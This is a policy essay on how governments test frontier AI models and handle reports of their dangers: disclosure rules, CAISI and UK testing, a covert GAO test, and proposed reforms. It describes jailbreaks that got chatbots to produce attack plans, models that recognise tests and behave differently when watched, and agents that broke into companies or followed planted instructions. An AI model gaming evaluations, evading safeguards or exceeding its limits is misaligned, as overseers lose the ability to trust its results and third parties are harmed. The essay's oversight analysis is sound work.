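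On May 12 WannaCry, malicious software that used EternalBlue to spread, locked more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. In England it disrupted at least 81 of the 236 trusts that run public health services, and hospitals cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. In June Russian military hackers used the same tool in NotPetya, an attack that the White House estimated caused $10 billion in damage. Microsoft had released a fix 59 days before WannaCry struck, so careless maintenance was partly to blame. But if the NSA had reported the flaw years earlier, far fewer vulnerable machines would have remained.

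The 2020 flaw was in the part of Windows that checks digital signatures, which computers use to confirm that a program or website is genuine. The NSA reported it to Microsoft, which released a fix on January 14, 2020, and for the first time the agency let a software maker publicly name it as the source. This flaw was also valuable for spying, but it threatened the American government's own computers, and the agency, which had set up its cybersecurity directorate a few months earlier, wanted companies to trust it.

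These two cases can't show how often the NSA makes each choice, because the public learned of one only through a theft and of the other because the agency wanted credit. But the theft does show that when the agency keeps a flaw, someone may steal it, in addition to the risk that an enemy will discover it independently.

### Would the process work for AI?

The 2017 rules cover flaws in software and hardware, but not clearly a model's dangerous abilities or new jailbreaks. If the NSA found a jailbreak that made a public model write working attacks, the rules wouldn't clearly require it to consider telling the developer, and it could keep the jailbreak for its own use. The rules also allow agreements with private companies to limit what the government discloses. Developers will want such agreements because the June order promises them confidentiality when they hand over a model.

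Models like Mythos can find thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software, according to Breaking Defense. The procedure for deciding which flaws to disclose also can't examine thousands individually, since it disclosed 39 in a year and ten agencies can object to each one. The sensible response would be to report all flaws by default and make agencies argue for the few they want to keep secret.

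AI also weakens the case for keeping software flaws secret. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied more than 200 secret flaws and estimated that outsiders independently found about 5.7% of them each year. At that rate, if an agency keeps a flaw secret for five years, there is a 25% chance that someone else will find it in that time (1 − 0.943⁵). If widely available models raised the yearly rate to 50%, which is a guess, the chance would be 97%. Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in current cryptography within months of each other. They may not have found the same ones, but the timing suggests that such flaws won't stay secret as long as EternalBlue did.

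If the NSA gets a first look at the companies' code-breaking results, the companies should send the same report on the same day to an agency with no offensive mission, such as CISA. That agency could set a deadline for the NSA to either help defenders or explain to the other departments why it needs more time.

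## Tests that governments run themselves

The NSA keeps its benchmark of hacking ability secret, but civilian bodies also test frontier models and have published some of their results. A government that runs its own tests doesn't have to wait for someone to report a danger, though it still needs a model to test. A developer can refuse to hand over an unreleased model, but it can't stop officials from downloading a model whose weights are public or opening an ordinary chatbot account.

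| Test | Developer's consent | What officials can learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release, by agreement | Needed | What the model can do, early enough to act | The developer chooses the model and the time allowed |
| On downloaded weights | Not needed once the weights are public | What the model can do, with as many repeats as testers like | Everyone else already has the model |
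| Through ordinary accounts, in secret | Not needed, though the company can close the account | Whether safeguards hold up against a customer | Covers only the product on sale |

### Testing before release

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with it in August 2024 and later renegotiated them. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also agreed to provide models before release, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the agreements a sharp change for a White House that had put fast innovation first.

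CAISI oversees an interagency task force that looks for dangers in hacking, biology and chemical weapons. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* notes that the administration did not disclose the details of the agreements or what controls it would impose after a bad result. The figure of 40 evaluations is hard to interpret because CAISI has published only a few of them, and a quick check of a minor update may count the same as a long study.

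The UK AI Security Institute, founded in November 2023, also tests by agreement. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, it reported finding universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. Its experts needed about 10 minutes to get past one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for a model released six months later. These times are more useful to an official than knowing only that a jailbreak exists.

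Government testers can also find flaws that a developer has missed. In September 2025 OpenAI announced that CAISI had discovered two weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with another technique could take over the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses within one business day. The company chose to publish this example, so it does not show how often government testing finds such flaws.

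Another government can cut off this access. The UK institute had helped test Fable before its launch, but British testers presumably lost access to both Fable and Mythos 5 in June, when Anthropic complied with the American order. They would have lost it even if Anthropic had been able to keep serving Americans.

Money matters most when testers are looking for rare behavior. If a model misbehaves once in 1,000 tasks, 100 test runs will miss it 90% of the time, and testers need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. At an illustrative $20 per run, testing one model for one such behavior would cost $60,000, and testing it for fifty would cost $3 million. Britain started its institute with £100 million in 2023, and Congress allowed CAISI's predecessor up to $10 million for 2024. Skilled staff may be even scarcer than money, because no government pays engineers close to the half a million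 dollars a year that Anthropic pays.

The biggest gap in government testing is models that companies keep for themselves, like the main one in the Hugging Face attack. CAISI has seen some unreleased models, but under a voluntary agreement the developer decides which ones.

### When a model notices the test

Tests are meant to predict how a model will behave in real use, and the prediction can fail if the model can tell it is being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which models had to sort 1,000 transcripts into tests and real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while people scored 0.92. Models have improved a great deal since, so the gap has probably narrowed or closed.

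A model that recognizes a test skews the results only if it then behaves differently. Suppose a model recognizes 80% of tests, and misbehaves in 1% of the tasks it recognizes as tests and 10% of those it believes are real. Testers will then see misbehavior in 2.8% of their runs (0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10%), less than a third of the real rate. This error is a bias, so more runs won't reduce it.

Test awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. In 2026, Anthropic's models broke into real companies after discounting evidence that their surroundings were real. A model that treats everything as an exercise may be more reckless in a test than in real use, so officials can't correct for test awareness by assuming that every result is too favorable.

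Testers have relied on the model's written reasoning to catch this, since a model that suspects a test often writes that down. This method is becoming less reliable. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without any visible reasoning. If the written reasoning doesn't mention a test, that is therefore weaker evidence than it was a year ago that the model didn't suspect one. Tests of ability are less affected because only a failure is ambiguous, while a model that completes a difficult attack has shown that it can, whatever it believed at the time.

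### Models that anyone can download

When a developer publishes a model's weights, officials can run it on their own machines, where the developer can't watch them, limit their time or withdraw the model. CAISI has done this with Chinese models. It published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models on September 30, 2025, and another of DeepSeek V4 Pro on May 1, 2026.

In the 2025 evaluation, CAISI gave the models openly malicious requests together with a common jailbreak. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of the requests, compared with 8% for the American models. AI agents built on that DeepSeek model were also, on average, 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had planted. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, presented the results as proof of American dominance. His department promotes American industry and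 so has a reason to publicize such findings, but exaggerating them would be risky because other researchers could download the same models and repeat the tests.

The 94% figure is useful to a business choosing a model, because it describes the model as released. It's less useful for judging what a determined attacker could do, since anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues did this to Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model for less than $200. An open-weight model's danger depends more on what it knows than on whether it refuses, so officials should remove the refusals before measuring what it can do, including how well it answers questions about pathogens.

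These tests need more hardware than an ordinary laboratory has. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte at one byte per parameter, so it needs at least 13 Nvidia H100 chips to fit in memory. Renting 16 of them at $2 an hour each costs $32 an hour, which any government can afford. Retraining the model to remove its refusals or improve its skills takes more chips and, above all, people who know how to do it, and a government without such people will underestimate what the model can do.

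### A covert test of four chatbots

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, tested consumer chatbots without telling the companies. Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, had asked it to study malicious uses of AI. GAO ran the tests in the spring, and its report, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), is dated October 16 and was released on November 18. Investigators picked the four most-used services, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and tested each once. They randomly assigned two to a scenario about a mass-casualty bombing and two to one about an attack on the electrical grid.

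*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary by the founder of a consulting firm, describes the procedure in more detail. The investigators posed as ordinary people with little knowledge of AI. They began with free accounts and later paid for three of the services to get higher limits. They planned to stop when a service produced potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without it. Their first prompts, taken from published sources such as academic studies, all failed. They then improvised follow-up questions using well-known techniques for getting around safeguards. All four services gave them the information they sought in less than 12 hours.

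To judge the answers, GAO consulted a bomb squad commander and an expert from an association of electric companies. Investigators also visited places and checked whether suggested materials were on sale, but they built nothing and could not verify every step. GAO called a plan viable if someone could probably carry it out with the information provided, which did not mean that the attack would succeed. *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) reports that the checks also found mistakes, including misplaced roads.

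Every service had refused some requests, removed information or suspended the investigators' account. But one company suspended the account only after testing had ended. Two others deleted parts of the conversations the next day, and GAO could not tell whether safeguards or errors caused the deletions.

| Company | Reply to GAO |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Accepted that a determined tester who lies about the purpose can get harmful content; could not verify the findings; disputed the comparison between models |
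| Google | GAO tested earlier models, and Google keeps improving them |
| OpenAI | Three of the 325 responses it reviewed fell short of its current policy |
| SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok | Works to improve safety with each release |

OpenAI's count supports GAO's point, even though it sounds reassuring. Three in 325 is a failure rate of 0.9%. If each prompt had an independent 0.9% chance of getting a bad answer, someone who sent 325 prompts would have a 95% chance of getting at least one. With a failure rate ten times lower, the chance would still be 26%. Real prompts aren't independent, because users learn from each refusal, and that probably makes a bad answer more likely.

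Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's technology audits, described a similar conversation with one company, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). Its representatives had sorted more than 300 of GAO's prompts and found that a third got harmless answers, a third got refusals and a third got redirected to something less harmful. These fractions must be rounded, because they add up to all of the prompts without counting any that got the answers GAO was seeking.

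### What the covert test can't show

GAO tried each service only once, so it can't say how often such attempts succeed. A single success rules out very little, since it could happen even with a service where only one attempt in 20 works. Four successes in four attempts are better evidence about the group. If all four services were equally weak and attempts succeeded less than 47% of the time, all four attempts would succeed in fewer than one in 20 such studies.

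Readers can't use the results to rank the companies. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that GAO did not disclose which service produced which result, though it shared findings with the companies that asked. GAO also withheld its prompts. Both choices are sensible for safety, but they prevent outsiders from repeating the study and let a company dispute it without much risk.

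It's also unclear how much the chatbots added. GAO acknowledged that the information wasn't new but argued that the danger was how quickly the services assembled it, in hours rather than weeks or months. That is plausible, but GAO ran only four tests, all with chatbots, so it did not measure how long someone with a search engine would have taken.

The products have changed since the spring, and the companies say they have improved their safeguards. The results don't cover the stronger models that companies use internally, or harder problems such as making a pathogen. But GAO found similar weaknesses at four companies, whereas Amazon had tested only Anthropic's models. GAO's findings therefore support an industry-wide rule much better than action against any one developer.

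### Who decides what the public learns

CAISI's results reach the public only if the administration allows it. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes three interventions in 2026. In April the White House removed CAISI's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days, which some attributed partly to hostility toward Anthropic. In May the Commerce Department took down a section of its website about the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI and gave no explanation. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models.

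Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reports that on June 9 The Wall Street Journal cited unnamed sources who said officials had told CAISI to pause public reports while they carried out the president's executive order. Later accounts may all rely on that story, so the order to pause may be less well confirmed than the number of articles about it suggests.

In response to the story, Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser on June 26. In the letter (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), he supported the NSA's new role but asked them to let CAISI continue its work and publish as much of it as possible. He argued that open results help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

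It is unclear whether the pause has ended. Officials had tied it to carrying out the executive order, and the framework the order called for has been ready since August, though its contents remain secret. The public has heard about CAISI's work mainly from people with a stake in it. In the dispute over Fable, both Anthropic and the Commerce official who defended the export controls cited CAISI to support their positions. CAISI's own assessment could have shown which of them had described it fairly.

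Governments have good reasons to keep some results secret, such as the prompts that defeat a safeguard or the details of an attack that still works, but those reasons don't justify withholding a summary of how capable a model is. If CAISI published only its tests of Chinese models, readers would learn a lot about DeepSeek's weaknesses and almost nothing about the American models that more of them use.

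The UK institute has kept publishing, though it is part of a government department and ministers could restrict it too. GAO works for Congress, so the White House could not have held back its study. Congress can ask GAO for more tests like this one whenever it wants public results, but GAO tested only what any customer can buy. Hassan plans to hold a hearing on AI risks soon after she takes over the Senate Homeland Security Committee in January.

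## Checking, combining and acting on reports

A finding, whether from a government's own test or a company's phone call, has to reach someone who can judge it and someone with the legal power to act on it. In the United States these people usually work in different departments, and no rule specifies whom a source should contact first.

### The path of the June report

Amazon took its warning about Claude Fable 5 to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whose department cannot test models or take them off the market. Bessent was a natural choice because he was already worried about AI. Mueller (2026) reported in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries* that banks feared an outage that would stop them from sending money.

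National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross convened a White House meeting after Amazon and at least five other companies called officials, according to The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown*. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) cites a US official who said that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then called Anthropic at President Trump's direction. After the order was issued, CAISI and the NSA examined Anthropic's repairs, found the first ones inadequate and asked for more. The heads of several agencies then approved the result one by one. A source told Axios that the dispute involved far more agencies than one would expect for a single technical issue.

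In this account, the people who handled the report before the order were mainly those with the authority to act. The two bodies with expert testers have a clear role only after the order.

### Who receives reports now

| Office | What it receives | Can it test a model? | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold Eagle, run by the Treasury | Software flaws | Not its job | Coordinate repairs |
| CAISI, in the Commerce Department | Models and findings from cooperating developers | Yes | Advise |
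| Bureau of Industry and Security, also in Commerce | Information about exports | Relies on others | Require export licenses |
| NSA | Intelligence; models under the June framework | Yes, for hacking | Label a model "covered" |
| CISA | Software flaws and cyber incidents | Not its job | Order civilian agencies to fix their own systems |
| FBI | Crimes | Not its job | Investigate and seize evidence |
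| California's Office of Emergency Services and Attorney General | Safety incidents; insiders' reports | No | The Attorney General can sue |
| EU AI Office | Developers' reports, incidents, insiders' reports | Yes, or it can hire experts | Demand information, fine developers, restrict or withdraw a model |

The European arrangement is simpler because one body, the AI Office, receives reports, can test models and can act. Under the AI Act, a panel of independent scientists can also send it a formal alert if they suspect that a model is dangerous. Fines can reach 3% of a developer's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. But a European company attacked by a model reports the break-in to its national cybersecurity or data protection authority, and officials there may not realize that the AI Office needs to know.

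The newest American recipient of reports is Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws. The White House order of June 2 told the Treasury to form it within 30 days to find and confirm flaws, avoid duplicate scanning and coordinate repairs. The White House (2026) launched it in mid-July. CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* (2026) reports that outsiders submit flaws they have found with AI through a platform developed with Carnegie Mellon University. Gold Eagle coordinates repairs but doesn't order companies to make them, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026).

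The order on the "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse", Gold Eagle, mentions only flaws in software, not dangerous models. Gold Eagle would accept the flaws that Fable found for Amazon's researchers, but the order gives it no role in dealing with the jailbreak that got Fable to find them. Anthropic has promised to join the clearinghouse, and separately to tell "appropriate government counterparts" about significant jailbreaks, but it didn't say who those counterparts are.

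Gold Eagle may also be short of staff. Katie Moussouris, the disclosure expert who reviewed Amazon's report, said in Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) that CERT/CC, the Carnegie Mellon center that handles the reports, lacks the analysts for a program of this size. Without more money, reports could wait weeks or months. For example, an office that can review 50 reports a day but receives 60 will have 1,000 waiting after 100 working days, and a new report will then wait 20 working days. CISA, which helps run Gold Eagle, is also losing experienced staff. In October, DiMolfetta reported in *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years* (2026) that Lindsey Cerkovnik, who helped oversee the agency's tracking of software flaws, was leaving.

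### Where reports get lost

No government office is responsible for receiving reports of jailbreaks. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the final version of the administration's framework has no process for companies to report incidents publicly, and Congress has not decided what counts as an incident or who should investigate one. Company representatives who read the framework in August could not copy it, so they are working from memory.

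A bad result in biology can get lost too, because the June framework covers only hacking. The NSA's director sets the threshold for coverage and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, objects that nobody outside the process checks either decision.

Reports can go astray even when the recipient is clear. CISA opened its own platform for reporting software flaws on September 17. CERT/CC's *VINCE-NT Launching Soon* says that all reports to CISA have had to go through CISA's platform since November 17. CERT/CC's older portal is still open, so someone who uses it out of habit may wait for CISA to act on a report that CISA never received.

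Some sources will avoid official channels. Gold Eagle rests, according to The Record, on a 2015 law that shields companies from some lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats. But a cybersecurity lawyer warned in *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) that a bank that submits its flaws could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits.

Deadlines are unclear as well. The order allows up to 30 days for government access to an unreleased model, and the law firm Pillsbury (2026) says earlier drafts reportedly considered up to 90. An article in Tech Policy Press raises the question of what happens if the time runs out before officials finish. Fortune (2026) reports that officials told companies to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible. Testers then see the version that customers will get, but they also find problems when a delay costs the developer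 most.

### When two reports are really one

In the example from the first section, 5% of models hide a serious danger, and a channel reports 40% of those and 4% of the harmless ones. One report raises the estimate that a model is dangerous from 5% to 34%. How much a second report adds depends on how the second source came to make it:

likelihood ratio of a second report = chance of it if the model is dangerous ÷ chance of it if the model is harmless

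Both chances assume that the first source has already reported. Of 1,000 models, the first source reports 20 of the 50 dangerous ones and 38 of the 950 harmless ones. Suppose the second source is independent and just as accurate. It would report 40% of those 20 dangerous models, or 8, and 4% of those 38 harmless ones, or about 1.5. About 84% of the models that both sources report (8 of 9.5) would be dangerous. The second report multiplies the odds that a model is dangerous by another 10, from 10:19 to 100:19.

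Now suppose the second source repeats whatever the first one reports. It will report all 20 dangerous models and all 38 harmless ones, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the official's estimate stays at 34%.

Most real sources fall in between. Suppose the second source repeats the first half the time and otherwise judges for itself:

- If the model is dangerous, the chance of a second report is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.70.
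- If the model is harmless, the chance is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.52.
- The likelihood ratio is 0.70 ÷ 0.52, or about 1.35.
- The odds become 10/19 × 1.35, or about 0.71, which is a probability of about 41%.

| How often the second source just repeats the first | Estimate after both reports |
|---|---|
| Never | 84% |
| 10% of the time | 64% |
| 25% | 51% |
| 50% | 41% |
| Always | 34% |

Even occasional copying makes a second source's agreement much weaker evidence. An independent source would report only 4% of the first source's false alarms, but one that copies one time in ten would report almost 14%.

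Amazon and five other companies warned officials about Fable. Six independent reports of this quality would raise the estimate from 5% to above 99.9%, but if the other five companies were only repeating Amazon's report, it would rise to just 34%. Public accounts don't establish which case is closer to the truth. Administration officials claimed that the other five had also unlocked the model's hacking abilities, but those companies called within a day of Amazon's call, so some of them may have heard about the jailbreak from Amazon.

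Sources that never speak to each other can still make the same error if they use the same method. If all six companies tested only Anthropic's models, all six could have mistaken a common ability for one that only Fable had. The same caution applies to Anthropic's defenders. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter against the restrictions. But one person, the former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos, organized the letter, and most signers probably relied on the same published descriptions of the jailbreak, so it is much weaker evidence than 150 separate tests would be.

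An official can often tell whether one source copied another by asking each when it first learned of the problem, from whom, and what evidence it had before then. If two reports share a mistake, such as a wrong date or a misspelled file name, one probably came from the other. The most useful second report uses a different kind of evidence, as when OpenAI and Hugging Face each found traces of the other in its own records.

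### Six steps for checking a tip

An official who receives a single tip about a model could work through it in this order:

1. Record the source's interests.
2. Ask what the source saw directly, and get the prompts, logs and model version.
3. Reproduce the finding.
4. Run the same test on other models, including weaker ones.
5. Show the developer the evidence and hear its answer.
6. Choose a response in proportion to what the first five steps found.

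The source's interests come first because they help an official decide how skeptical to be and what the report might leave out, but they are a bad reason to dismiss it. The second step separates observation from inference. For example, Hugging Face was right that an AI agent had attacked it, but its guesses about where the agent came from were wrong. The fourth step matters most for jailbreaks, since nearly every model has some.

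The fifth step needs an exception. If an insider reports that a company is hiding something, officials should order the company to preserve its records before they reveal what they know.

The steps can be done quickly. By the evening of June 12, Anthropic had confirmed that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws as Fable. A government with accounts on the main models could have confirmed this within hours.

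| Step | What is known about June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Record interests | Amazon's stake in Anthropic was public; no account says whether officials weighed it |
| Ask what the source saw | Amazon gave officials a report; what the other five companies provided is unclear |
| Reproduce the finding | The government ran tests, but accounts differ on when |
| Test other models | No public sign that officials did so before the order |
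| Hear the developer | Officials and Anthropic talked for hours, but Anthropic says it got only a verbal description |
| Respond in proportion | Commerce restricted both models for every foreign national |

A US official told Axios that the government ran its own tests once it was clear that the issue needed attention. The news site iClarified (2026), relaying other coverage, reported that the tests took place between the first White House meeting and the decision to restrict the models. Both accounts could be right if the tests took place late on Thursday or on Friday morning.

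Officials did have an answer on the fourth step. One told Axios that other models weren't national security threats because they didn't surpass the bar Mythos had set. This claim is about the models' overall ability, which would matter if the jailbreak had unlocked it. But Anthropic found that several less capable models could do everything Amazon's report showed Fable doing. The official's best reply is that a gap in a stronger model's safeguards deserves more concern because the next jailbreak may unlock more. That would justify asking for a quick repair, which Anthropic eventually made.

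Sometimes officials should act before they finish checking. A rough rule is to do so when

probability of danger × harm expected during the check > cost of acting during the check

Suppose a check takes two days, and withdrawing the model for two days costs its users and developer $100 million. If the danger has a 34% probability of being real, officials should withdraw the model before checking only if a real danger would do more than about $290 million of harm in those two days. At 84%, the threshold is about $120 million. In June, roughly a day passed between Jassy's call and the order, so officials evidently thought the model could stay available that long. That was enough time to run Amazon's tests on a few other models.

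### Sixteen years of warnings about Bernard Madoff

The Securities and Exchange Commission made the opposite mistake with Bernard Madoff, a money manager who ran the largest known Ponzi scheme, paying earlier investors with newer investors' money. When he confessed in December 2008, his clients' statements showed about $65 billion, most of which had never existed.

Harry Markopolos, an analyst at a rival firm in Boston, first warned the SEC in 2000. His employer had asked him to copy Madoff's strategy, and he worked out that it would have required more options than existed in the whole market. In November 2005 he sent the SEC a document titled *The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud*, which listed about 30 warning signs.

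The SEC's inspector general, David Kotz, explained the failure in a 2009 report, *Investigation of Failure of the SEC to Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme*. Kotz counted six substantial complaints between 1992 and 2008. The SEC responded with three examinations and two investigations but never confirmed with an outside party that Madoff was making the trades he claimed. Kotz found no evidence of bribery or improper pressure. He blamed inexperienced staff who accepted Madoff's explanations, and examiners who looked for trading ahead of clients' orders, the offense they knew best, when the complaints pointed to something else.

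Judged against the six steps, the staff weighed Markopolos's interests badly. They were skeptical of him partly because he was not one of Madoff's investors or employees, and because they thought he wanted a reward. He was a competitor, but anyone could check the reasoning he had supplied.

The staff also skipped the third step. In 2004 examiners drafted a letter asking the industry's regulator for Madoff's trading data, but didn't send it because reviewing the answer would take too long. In 2006 Madoff gave investigators his account number at the Depository Trust Company, which holds shares on behalf of brokers, and assumed they would check it and catch him. They never got the records. Kotz did, and found that on one day in January 2005 the account held less than $18 million of the relevant shares, while a single client fund's statement showed about $2.5 billion.

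The complaints had also gone to different offices. Washington and New York examined Madoff at the same time without knowing it, until Madoff himself told one of the teams about the other. Reports lose most of their value when they are scattered like this. Suppose an official thinks a money manager has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a fraud, and each complaint is 10 times as likely if he is a fraud as if he isn't. Three offices with one complaint each would put the chance at about 1%, and each could reasonably move on. One office with all three would put it at about 50%. That is too high for Madoff, because several of his critics had noticed the same implausibly steady returns, so their complaints were not fully independent. But even a 10% chance would have easily justified a letter to the Depository Trust Company.

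### How a response affects the next report

Companies and their employees notice how officials respond to reports, and a harsh response can make developers and testers warier. A developer that fears an order may look less hard for jailbreaks, and a partner that finds one may tell nobody. After the June order, Stamos told Axios that the government had set a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research. Herrera and Nolan reported that Amazon employees joked that their own company had "snitched."

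Insiders are more easily discouraged when governments don't act on reports. In 2003, staff at one hedge fund expressed doubts about Madoff in internal emails. The fund reduced its investment but didn't tell the SEC, which found the emails in a routine examination in 2004. Markopolos was unusual in continuing to write to the SEC about Madoff for eight years.

How officials respond to a report affects future reporting, and that effect can outweigh the effect on the case at hand. To use invented rates, if officials respond harshly to 90% of correct reports and sources come to report only 15% of dangers, officials will deal with about 14% of dangers. If they respond mildly to 60% of correct reports and sources report 40% of dangers, they will deal with 24%. If they act on only 10% of correct reports and sources report 20% of dangers, they will deal with 2%. An agency that tracks only how firmly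 it acts will not notice when sources report less.

Two older programs let the government act on a danger without punishing whoever reported it. American pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA, which runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System and removes names before anyone else sees the reports. If a pilot reports an accidental violation within 10 days, the aviation regulator normally imposes no penalty. NASA receives about 100,000 reports a year. Since 1993, the Justice Department has given automatic immunity to the first company that confesses to a cartel before an investigation begins. Applications for immunity rose from about one a year to more than one a month.

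An AI regulator could give developers that report jailbreaks of their own models a deadline to fix them, and keep emergency orders for developers that hide jailbreaks or miss the deadline. Developers might then report trivial problems to gain protection from these orders, so the protection should cover only the specific weakness they disclose. Officials should also tell every source within a few weeks whether they have checked its report, even if they can't say what they found.

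### Four competing reforms

| Reform | What it would improve | Main objection | A version that partly meets the objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single intake office | Gets reports to the right people and connects related ones | It becomes a target for thieves, and one office's mistakes affect every report | A shared index without technical details |
| Duties on cloud hosts | Reveals large training runs and serious misuse | Fines for missed cases can produce a flood of useless reports | Automatic reports of large runs; few, detailed reports of misuse |
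| Rewards for insiders | Makes it affordable to speak | Speculative and false claims | Rewards only for confirmed reports; bans for repeated baseless claims |
| Safe harbor for testers | More people test models and report what they find | Attackers can pretend to be testers | Protection only for testers who register or report promptly |

A single intake office is the most direct solution to the Madoff problem. The SEC built a central system for tips after the scandal and has used it since 2011. The main objection to such an office for AI is security. Moussouris calls a central store of unrepaired flaws "a juicy target for adversaries," and the department that runs Gold Eagle has had trouble protecting its own systems. Bracken (2026) reported on December 1, in *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate*, that bank regulators were defending their cybersecurity before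 Congress after a breach of a Treasury system.

Trust is another difficulty. Stamos wants to rebuild CISA, which he says had this role before the administration cut it back. Moussouris argues that researchers have trusted CERT/CC and CISA for decades but do not trust the Treasury. An office under political control could also bury a report, and the White House has restricted what CAISI publishes.

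An index would avoid much of this. Each office would keep its own reports but enter four facts in a shared list: the model, the kind of danger, the date and a contact. Anyone who stole the list would learn little, but an official could see that two other offices had complaints about the same model. Such a list would have been enough to connect the SEC's two examinations. It would not help with reports that no office accepts, such as those about jailbreaks, so someone would still have to take responsibility for them. CAISI is the best candidate because it has testers, provided it can send its findings to Congress as well as to the Commerce Secretary.

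Reporting requirements for hosts work well for facts that need no judgment, such as the size of a training run, but governments can learn little from those facts about whether a model is dangerous.

Whistleblower rewards help most when the danger is inside the company and only employees can see it, but California would need larger fines to fund the rewards and enough staff to read the extra tips.

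A safe harbor is a promise that testers who act in good faith won't face lawsuits or lose their accounts. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends one for outside evaluators, alongside protection for whistleblowers. Testers need it because the methods that reveal a weak safeguard usually break a developer's terms of use. In 2022 the Justice Department said it would not prosecute good-faith security research, but that policy doesn't stop a company from suing or closing an account. Attackers could pose as testers, and government auditors have shown how easily someone can lie about their purpose. Requiring testers to register in advance, or to report what they find within a few days, would exclude most attackers, who don't want to do either. But a safe harbor covers only models that outsiders can already reach. It also doesn't ensure that the testing is good, and Brundage and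 colleagues argue that auditing frontier companies will need oversight of the auditors and clear rules on liability.

Requiring hosts to report large training runs, offering rewards and creating a safe harbor would all increase the number of reports, and an index would help officials connect them, but none of these measures would supply people to check the reports. An office that already takes months to read a report would take longer with twice as many, so governments should fund testers before adopting the measures that would increase reporting. The requirement for hosts is a partial exception, because a few dozen reports a year would need very little staff.
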